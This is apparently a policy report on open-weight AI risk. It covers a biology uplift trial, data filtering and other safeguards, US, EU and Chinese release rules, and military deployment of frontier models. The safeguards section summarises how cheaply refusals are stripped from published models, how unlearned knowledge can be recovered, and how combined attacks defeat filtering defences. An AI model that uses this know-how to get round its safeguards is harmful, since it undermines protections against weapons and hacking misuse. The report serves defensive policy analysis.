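Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages they tracked. This fairly consistent pattern suggests a modest benefit that the main result was too crude to detect. Getting further may matter more outside the trial, where someone could keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

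Participants with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went on, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA, they often supplied the wrong sequences and materials. Better models could correct those errors, but teaching manual skill would be harder.

None of the participants was trying to cause harm, and a team, a trained biologist or someone with more time might achieve more with the same models. But the researchers provided a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find without attracting attention.

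The trial compared closed models with the internet, so it can't show what one more open model adds to those already available. But it has become more relevant to open models as they have improved. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were all on sale when the trial began. Epoch scores them between 143 and 147, and several open models published since then score higher. If ability in biology has kept pace with general ability, people can now download models that offer roughly the help the participants had. The trial suggests that this would help novices modestly, but it doesn't show how much K3 or its successors might help them.

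### Whether safeguards can survive release

Risk estimates for open models usually assume that an attacker can remove the model's refusals, and so far that has been correct. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI's researchers retrained refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. Özcan and colleagues report that after gpt-oss was released, outsiders produced hundreds of versions without the guardrails. AISI's testers say that safeguards barely hindered their tests of recent open models.

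Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, or to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that forgetting techniques tend to only hide the knowledge, and others can recover it with little effort. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. If so, attackers gain the most from removing safeguards on the strongest open models, where developers also rely on them most.

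A more promising idea is to keep dangerous material out of the model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They first searched the training documents for words common in writing about biological threats. More than 90 percent of the documents contained fewer than two such words and were kept. A small AI model then read the rest and judged which were really about dangerous subjects. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training. In a stricter version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8 percent of the total.

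They then trained several models from scratch, some on all the documents and some on the filtered ones. They tested for dangerous knowledge with harmless questions that experts had written to stand in for dangerous ones. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models still did poorly after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps.

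This is the best result so far for a safeguard that stays in the weights, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. A second kind of safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences the researchers tried held against attackers who combined methods. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion weights, about a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3, and the researchers did not try to make them competitive. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology it had learned, though the experiment can't show whether it would.

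OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of some biology material. Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect from this when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Their result is compatible with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove the dangerous part of the subject entirely, because halving the material still leaves a model a great deal to learn from. It suggests that light filtering does little to make a model safer.

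Research since then has been encouraging but incomplete. Tse and colleagues reviewed several studies and concluded that models trained on filtered data resist tampering far better than models with safeguards added afterwards, and that filtering doesn't weaken unrelated abilities. They add that nobody yet knows which documents give a model which abilities, or how to identify the relevant ones reliably at the scale of a frontier model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is also cautious about how well any safeguard for open models will eventually work, though it expects a combination of several to help substantially.

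Filtering is likely to be most useful in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised. It would be harder to apply to hacking, because a model learns much of that skill from ordinary programming, and few people would want an open model that can't write code. Even in biology, removing knowledge to stop an attacker also removes it for legitimate users, such as a vaccine researcher who may need to know how a virus spreads. The developer could offer a fuller version through an API to people it has checked.

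An attacker who finds that a filtered model lacks knowledge of virology can also switch to an unfiltered model of similar ability. Filtering therefore reduces the danger mainly when the filtered model is stronger than the available unfiltered ones, and only until someone publishes an unfiltered model that matches it.

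## What governments require before a release

A government might be able to stop other developers from publishing dangerous models if it has the legal power and acts before the weights are public. The US government has relied mainly on voluntary reviews and, in one case, an emergency order. The European Union has binding rules for the largest models, and China has drafted export licences for weights.

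### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a programme through which AI companies could show the government their strongest models before release. The order concerns "covered frontier models", whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

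A company may ask for this decision while it is still developing a model. If the model qualifies, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The public launch may come after that. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm.

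Trump did not specify what officials should do if they think a model is too dangerous to release. The threshold also concerns only hacking, so the programme would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 can be read to authorize mandatory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The word "publication" should reassure developers of open models, but the limit applies only to the powers in section 3. Officials keep any powers they have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic ten days after the order.

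Officials presented the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, said he could see reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). The secrecy prevents the public from checking which models qualify or how officials treat the companies that take part.

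### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Both products use the same underlying model, but Anthropic designed Fable 5 for the public and lifted some safeguards in Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

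Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. The Indian Express reported that the government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 around the beginning of July, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Anthropic had warned that it was "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so officials presumably knew the safeguards were imperfect when they accepted them.

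The order's legal basis is debatable because customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so serving a foreign customer may not count as exporting the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, treats the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and recommends that AI companies consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

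### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It first offered the model to a small group of vetted partners and gave officials the partners' details. The 60-day deadline for designing the voluntary framework had not passed, so OpenAI was following an improvised process. According to TechCentral, the company called this a short-term step and objected to making such oversight permanent. Altman wrote that extensive testing was "not a bad idea", but he didn't like the government "picking the customers".

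OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly in July, after further tests and meetings with officials. Axios reported that the administration had "approved" the launch, although the June order did not require approval. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but that would have been a considerable commercial risk because the government had just shown what it could do to a competitor.

The American system is stricter in practice than the executive order suggests, at least for closed models. Officials could ask OpenAI for a limited release because the company still held the weights and could add customers gradually.

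### Why the American reviews leave out open models

At the meeting on 4 August, officials told companies that the framework would not cover open-weight models from China. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in the Straits Times, called this a setback for Amodei, who wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Mitchell's sources said that open models in general are currently exempt, but that the administration might later remove the exemption.

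The exemption probably matters more for American developers than for Chinese ones. Moonshot was unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA anyway, whereas Meta or OpenAI might have. American officials can also test a Chinese model without its developer's help once the weights are public, and they tested Kimi K3 even before its weights came out.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross opposed regulation in general, saying it would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. This is a reason to keep tests flexible, but not to exempt open models from them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that publishing weights is a business decision, which shouldn't excuse a company from reducing the risks its model creates.

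The case for an exemption has also weakened since August. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. In September, however, an American developer reported that the newest open model from Z.AI (Zhipu) could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld that model from general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites the developer's report in a joint investigation with the House's China committee, but does not name the developer in the foreword. An American developer has a commercial interest in making Chinese models sound dangerous. But the five-month gap is in line with the lag that AISI measured, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated the Z.AI model the most capable open model at hacking.

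Export law has long treated public information differently from private technology. A January 2025 rule from the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the rule excluded open-weight models. The Commerce Department's reason, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, was that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration rescinded the whole rule in May 2025.

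The government might still try to stop an American company from publishing a model's weights. A letter like the one to Anthropic would forbid the company to give foreigners the weights without a licence, which would rule out a public download page that foreigners can use. The company could reply that export controls no longer apply to information once it is published, and that blocking publication violates its right to free speech. Neither 2026 case tests these arguments, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both offering closed models.

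### Bans, distillation and chips

In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and of improperly distilling American models. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the performance of its K3 model and credited its own changes to the architecture. Both could be partly right, since a company can improve a model's architecture and also train it on a competitor's outputs.

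In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI also accused people associated with Moonshot of distillation. The House committee says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs. This is reasonably strong evidence that someone collected outputs on a large scale, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much any Chinese model improved as a result.

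In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, an unnamed source partly blamed the delay to Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, on increasingly effective barriers to distillation. If that is true, Z.AI was relying to some extent on the outputs of American models. However, the source may not know all the causes, and Z.AI did not respond to Reuters.

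The US government has not yet imposed a general ban on Chinese open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban particular models on national security grounds. The Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the industry letter. Amodei has publicly opposed banning open weights. The report is awkward for him but doesn't quite contradict his position, because a company could oppose a ban and still want narrower restrictions.

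Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the US government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. American companies generally need a licence to send controlled technology to organisations on this list. Z.AI was already on it for other reasons and published its model anyway, so a listing doesn't stop a Chinese company from releasing weights.

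Restricting chips may have more effect. A new Commerce Department rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The department's 1 December guidance gave some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects barriers to distillation to slow updates to existing models sooner. He expects limits on computing to have a major effect on training new flagship models.

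Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents much of its computing power abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all of that computing power could lengthen the usual gap between major releases from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. The loss would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and it would come too late to affect K3.

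### What Congress has proposed

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026. Despite the bill's interest in dangerous models, no developer would need permission to publish one. According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to:

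- find and address barriers to using American open models;
- work with American companies and startups to increase their use;
- assess foreign adversaries' models for risks to data, supply chains and national security, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons;
- publish its findings and compare the foreign models' cost, performance and adoption with those of American ones.

The bill counts only models from US persons as "qualified open models" and excludes those from specified foreign adversaries or entities they control. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard because officials would promote American models while publicising the dangers of foreign ones. That is a fair description of the bill, though a government may have good reason to test foreign software more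 closely. The tests would be more useful to buyers if the department also tested American models for the same dangers.

A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September, the last recorded step. It still needed a vote in the full committee and then in both chambers. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers.

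The FRONTIER Act would require companies training the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and undergo independent reviews (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill sets a standard that weighs a model's expected benefits against its remaining catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). That balance would be harder to judge for an open model, because both its benefits and its risk depend on what strangers do with it. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without her Republican co-author, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

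A July bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That could work for models on a company's servers, but for an open-weight model, officials could at most order American hosts to stop offering it.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it, but they don't need the state's approval before doing so.

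### The European exemption and its limit

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Regulators and businesses can examine such a model themselves, so they need private documents less. The guidelines of the European Commission, the EU's executive, don't count a licence as open-source if it makes large commercial users negotiate separately. Kimi K3's licence has such a condition, so Moonshot probably couldn't claim the exemption.

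The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Publishing weights lets outsiders look for dangers, but it doesn't ensure that the developer has looked for or reduced them. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, though this last duty has little point when the developer gives the weights away.

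The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A common estimate for language models is six operations per active weight per token of training text. By that estimate, a model with 50 billion active weights, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the threshold. Its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it would, but could argue that the model was not capable enough to count as having systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable.

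The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Developers don't need the European Commission's permission before releasing a model. A careful company may keep a model private for fear of a fine, but a careless one can still release it and contest any fine afterwards. A company in China with no European business has less to fear because the Commission would struggle to collect the fine.

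The rules also do little to constrain people who alter a published model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing, and the House committee puts the cost of doing so for Z.AI's model at a few thousand dollars.

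### China's draft controls on weights

In July, Chinese officials met leading technology companies to discuss limiting overseas access to the country's strongest models, including unreleased ones. In a public speech that month, President Xi had encouraged open source but warned about how fast AI was advancing, according to The Wire China.

On 16 October the government published a draft list of 40 additions to its export controls, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights and core private technology of a large model that met any one of three tests:

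- training used at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten on a public measure of ability, use, safety or efficiency, among others.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had met the first test. The largest training run used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but a fifth of the Chinese one. Four models, including Kimi K3, had at least two trillion weights. Chinese developers often build models that activate only a small part of their weights at a time, which reduces the operations needed for training. The model in the EU example, with 50 billion active weights, could have 2.5 trillion in total and fall under the Chinese draft because of its size.

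Developers could avoid the size test by building smaller models. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in November with 750 billion weights and claims it performs like a model three or four times as large. GLM-5.4 would not meet the first two tests but could still meet the third, which is vague enough to cover many models because different rankings measure different things.

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft leaves access through APIs, websites and apps uncontrolled. The American approach in June was almost the reverse. The Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to a hosted model, and the government left published weights alone. China's approach does more to keep a dangerous tool out of foreign hands, since the developer can still monitor API customers. But ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly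 meant to protect Chinese intellectual property. Chinese officials might therefore refuse a licence for a safe model with valuable technology and grant one for a dangerous model that has little new in it.

The draft also doesn't settle whether putting weights on a public website counts as an export. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Registration does not itself require a licence. Technology that is already public is outside the controls, so developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules are final. The consultation was due to close on 15 November.

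### Powers before and after publication

The table lists what each government could do about a dangerous open-weight model. The entries for the United States and China include some inferences, because nobody has tested the American export powers on an open release and the Chinese rules are still a draft.

| | Before publication | After publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No general power to require approval. Officials could ask a company to wait, or try an export order against an American one | Officials can prosecute people who misuse the model, or restrict who buys or hosts it |
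| European Union | The developer has to assess and reduce systemic risks, but needs no approval | The Commission can fine the developer and order it to withdraw the model |
| China | Under the draft, officials could refuse a licence if publication counts as an export | The draft excludes technology that is already public; officials could still put pressure on a Chinese developer |

The Chinese draft comes closest to giving a government the power to stop publication, but it applies only to Chinese exporters. The United States has the most influence over American companies. If OpenAI wanted to publish the weights of a model that was good at hacking, US officials could ask it to wait, even though their framework currently leaves out open models, and the GPT-5.6 case suggests that a request may be enough. They could not do the same with Z.AI. The EU's rules cover both companies when they offer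 models in Europe, but the Commission is likely to be most effective against a company with European revenue to lose.

Once a model is published, all three governments can only punish people or restrict businesses. In June Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whether the models are open or closed. This may deter some criminals in the United States, but attackers abroad have less reason to worry. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the House committee describe a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Even if police catch the attacker, anyone who kept a copy of that model can still run it.

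## How frontier models reach classified networks through several clouds

The US government is also a customer of the companies whose releases it reviews. Most frontier models are closed, so an agency that wants one on a classified network needs the developer to supply a copy. The agency usually also needs a cloud company to run the model and a software company to connect the model to the agency's data.

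### From contract to update

The process starts with a contract that sets the price and the permitted uses. In summer 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). A contract alone doesn't put a model on a classified network. When the Pentagon launched its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, that December, Anthropic was the only one of the four whose models were also part of classified work.

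The next step is security authorization, which applies to a particular service on a particular cloud. Washington Technology reported that in April 2026 OpenAI gained a Moderate authorization from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. By the end of May, AWS was offering GPT-5.4 in GovCloud, its region for unclassified government work. Approval at FedRAMP's High level and at impact levels 4 and 5 followed on 25 June, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). (Bedrock is Amazon's service for running AI models.) A military office that needed impact level 5 therefore had to wait about a month after the model arrived in GovCloud. None of these approvals covers Secret data.

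For Secret work, the model has to run in an isolated cloud region. Claude became available in one through a 2024 deal between Anthropic, Amazon and Palantir, a company that builds data software for the military. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that Amazon and Palantir ran the cloud and the secure software that hosted the model.

The model then needs access to the agency's documents. The agency could train it on secret files, and the Pentagon has reportedly discussed doing so. But a user with the right prompts might extract secrets from the model. Intelligence agencies show analysts only the reports they need for their own work, and a model trained on everything would undermine that rule.

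German describes a safer method called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose an analyst who covers Iraq asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf:

1. Before she asks anything, software has converted the agency's reports into text and indexed them by meaning in secure libraries.
2. The system searches only the library that she has clearance to use.
3. It sends the relevant passages to the model along with her question.
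4. The model writes an answer, and the system can delete the whole exchange when she finishes.

If she asks for the names of American agents in China, the search finds nothing because her library contains no such reports. This method should also make the model easier to replace, since the secrets stay in the library, which the agency can connect to another model. An agency that had fine-tuned a closed model on its files would have to repeat the training on the replacement.

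New versions go through much of this process again. In late May GovCloud customers were getting GPT-5.4, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly in July, and Amazon brought two of its models, Terra and Luna, to GovCloud on 24 August. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) puts Terra at about the level of GPT-5.5. The announcement did not include GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI's competitors usually compare their own models with. Updates to a classified region are unlikely to be faster, because staff also have to move each version across the gap between networks.

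### Three months instead of eighteen

Newer AI suppliers say the military now brings them onto Secret and Top Secret systems in less than three months. The process used to take 18 months or longer, according to *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

These are the suppliers' own estimates, and it isn't clear which steps they include. A supplier might stop counting once officials approve its model, before anyone has connected the model to an agency's data. Still, a large improvement is plausible. A new model can run on a cloud that already has approval, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic had "paved the way" for the others. The Pentagon also had a reason to hurry after it fell out with Anthropic in February. If that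 urgency explains most of the improvement, approvals could slow again.

The Pentagon was slower to add models to GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform. In December 2025 officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini there. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later. An agency can therefore wait much longer than three months for a model it has already chosen. Contract negotiations may have caused some of the delay, so this doesn't disprove the suppliers' claim about security approval.

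### OpenAI's agreement with Amazon

In March 2026 OpenAI signed a deal to sell its models to US defence and other government agencies through AWS, for both classified and unclassified work. Sriram reported for Reuters that the deal lets OpenAI support the Pentagon under the contract it won in late February. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft already allowed sales to national security customers on other clouds.

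Amazon hosts OpenAI's models and has also agreed to sell OpenAI's products to other US government customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships*, which relays a report by The Information. An agency that already buys from Amazon may be able to add OpenAI's models to an existing arrangement, which could save time.

One source told The Information that OpenAI's Pentagon contract would probably bring in only millions of dollars over 15 months, a small amount next to the $30 billion in revenue the company projected for 2026. OpenAI may value the contract more as a way to persuade large companies that its products are trustworthy.

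Neither Sriram nor PYMNTS reports who controls deployment. OpenAI could refuse to supply a new model, but its control over a copy already on Amazon's classified servers depends on the contract. Selling through Amazon could mean anything from OpenAI closely supervising deployment to OpenAI just giving Amazon a copy and collecting payment.

### The eight agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS would deploy AI on its classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers impact levels 6 and 7. DISA's published scale stops at level 6, but officials use "level 7" for more sensitive systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls level 7 a "semi-official term", and DefenseScoop says it includes Top Secret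 information.

Breaking Defense wrote that the eight companies' AI was now approved for both levels, but DefenseScoop could not establish whether all of them had full authorization. DefenseScoop's account is safer to rely on, because the Pentagon announced that the companies "will provide resources" for deployment, and a spokesperson said that some were still finalising their contracts. The Pentagon did not disclose any payments or say when the AI would be available.

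The eight companies also differ in what they supply. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, offer closed frontier models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly provide clouds, though Google has one too. Nvidia and Reflection help supply open models. If OpenAI stopped supplying a model, Google might offer a substitute, but Oracle would need another developer's model to host. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he had wanted open models, proprietary models and infrastructure companies to get "diversity of supply". An agency may have only two or three real alternatives for any single task.

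### GenAI.mil and its users

GenAI.mil offers chatbots to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It launched with Gemini and has since added Grok and a version of ChatGPT called ChatGPT Mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that all three had cleared level 5, so staff can use them for sensitive unclassified work but not for Secret files. ChatGPT Mil is for document-heavy work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. At launch it offered chat, file uploads, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT for repeated tasks, and officials promised more functions later.

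The Pentagon also wants to extend the platform to levels 6 and 7, according to Andrew Mapes, then its acting deputy chief digital and AI officer, in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). He expected more models within a few months. The August launches added them, but only at level 5.

Officials say GenAI.mil was already a success by May, after five months. The War Department counted more than 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out several steps towards a goal. It also claimed the platform had cut many tasks from months to days, but gave no examples or measurements. The number of users is more impressive than the number of prompts. If "tens of millions" means between 10 and 99 million, users sent an average of between about 8 and 76 prompts each in five months. The heaviest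 users presumably sent far more, so many people may have tried the platform and hardly returned.

Some staff do rely on it. In September one official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that they used it for anything they could, and wouldn't look at their team's work unless the team had run it through AI at least once. Another complained that GenAI.mil had no API, couldn't work inside their inbox and didn't let them build agents. That official paid for Claude at home and said they could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

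This twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and slow government software may explain part of it. The complaint about agents also seems to conflict with the Pentagon's figures. In July, Pentagon staff were training sailors to build agents, so the official may have lacked access to that tool or wanted agents that could act in other programs. The missing API is a more serious problem because programmers need one to build the platform's models into the software their colleagues already use. Adding a fourth chatbot on any cloud would not fix that.

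### What NSPM-11 orders

The White House issued NSPM-11, its AI policy for the national security enterprise, on 5 June 2026. Section 4(a) gave the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies with intelligence branches 120 days, until 3 October, to update how they buy AI. The White House wants them to bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors quickly, and to close the gap between the AI available to the public and to national security staff.

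The order requires officials to revise their procedures, but it sets no minimum number of suppliers and doesn't require an agency to keep a second model ready. It also covers only models, so an agency could buy from five developers, run all their models on Amazon's cloud, reach them through Palantir, and still comply with section 4(a).

Section 4 also required White House officials to plan, within 90 days, how to give agencies enough computing power, including through new high-security facilities. Defence and intelligence leaders had 120 days to start exchanging data and models across several secure networks. An agency might then be able to use a model that another had already installed, but would still need permission to run it with its own data.

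By the deadline the Pentagon had added two models to GenAI.mil and, by Michael's account, moved most of its classified work from Claude to other models. Both steps fit the order, but the Pentagon had planned the first in December and started the second in February, before the memorandum existed. No agency appears to have announced a revised buying process by early October. Agencies may still have met the deadline, since section 4(a) doesn't require a public report and some of the guidance under the memorandum is classified.

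### Developer, cloud and integrator

An agency can depend on the company that developed its model, the company that runs the servers, or the company whose software connects the model to data and users (the integrator). OpenAI's freedom to sell on any cloud affects each of these dependencies differently.

| Dependence on | If the company stops supplying the agency | What a free choice of cloud changes |
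| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer, such as OpenAI | The agency has to approve, connect and learn another model | It may find a replacement on the cloud it already uses |
| The cloud, such as AWS | The agency has to move its data and software to another authorized region | It may be able to keep the same model |
| The integrator, such as Palantir | The agency has to rebuild the links between the model, its data and its users | Very little |

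Suppose the Navy office from the earlier example uses an OpenAI model to search Secret maintenance reports, through Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. If Amazon raises its prices, the office could ask to run the same model on Microsoft's classified cloud. OpenAI's contract always allowed the use of Microsoft's cloud, and the newer terms would let the office choose Google's or Oracle's instead. Someone has to install and authorize the model on the new cloud, copy the reports there and reconnect the software, so the office can switch quickly only if it has already prepared a second cloud.

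If OpenAI withdraws the model, the office needs a different one, perhaps Gemini or Grok, because moving to Microsoft's cloud doesn't help. AWS's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock* describes a single API that lets customers change models without rewriting their applications. That makes an office less dependent on one developer, but building everything around Amazon's API may make it more dependent on Amazon. Bedrock also accepts requests in OpenAI's API format, which should make it easier to leave AWS.

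If Palantir is the problem, the office might turn to a competitor such as Ask Sage, which sells an interface to several approved models and has subscribers in 27 government agencies. Ask Sage could probably replace a simple chatbot sooner than a system Palantir built around the Navy's own data and procedures. OpenAI's right to use any cloud would not affect the switch.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

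The Pentagon's move away from Claude is the best available test of these distinctions. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products, after the two sides disagreed over limits on military use. The US and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so military staff had to replace the model during a war.

Claude was part of Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence such as satellite images and drone footage. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites sources who told the BBC that Claude and other models processed this data for tasks such as identifying possible targets. The sources also said that officials often used Maven to write one-page briefs for their superiors. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict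 Claude?*, Kahn said that Claude worked like a chatbot on top of existing software and could not fire a weapon.

A source close to Palantir called it "simple" to remove one model and install another, and Scientific American reported that the swap takes minutes. Palantir had a commercial interest in seeming easy to work with, but the claim is believable for the model alone. Disconnecting Claude from each tool separately and getting the replacement through security reviews takes longer. Experienced users also have to learn which mistakes the new model tends to make. Kahn worried that at first they would look for Claude's usual errors and miss the new model's.

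Michael had said he was "pretty confident" that the department could meet the deadline without major disruption. On 10 September, two weeks after the deadline, he told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the remaining work would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October, a little over seven months after the move began, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. A spokesperson later confirmed this to MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

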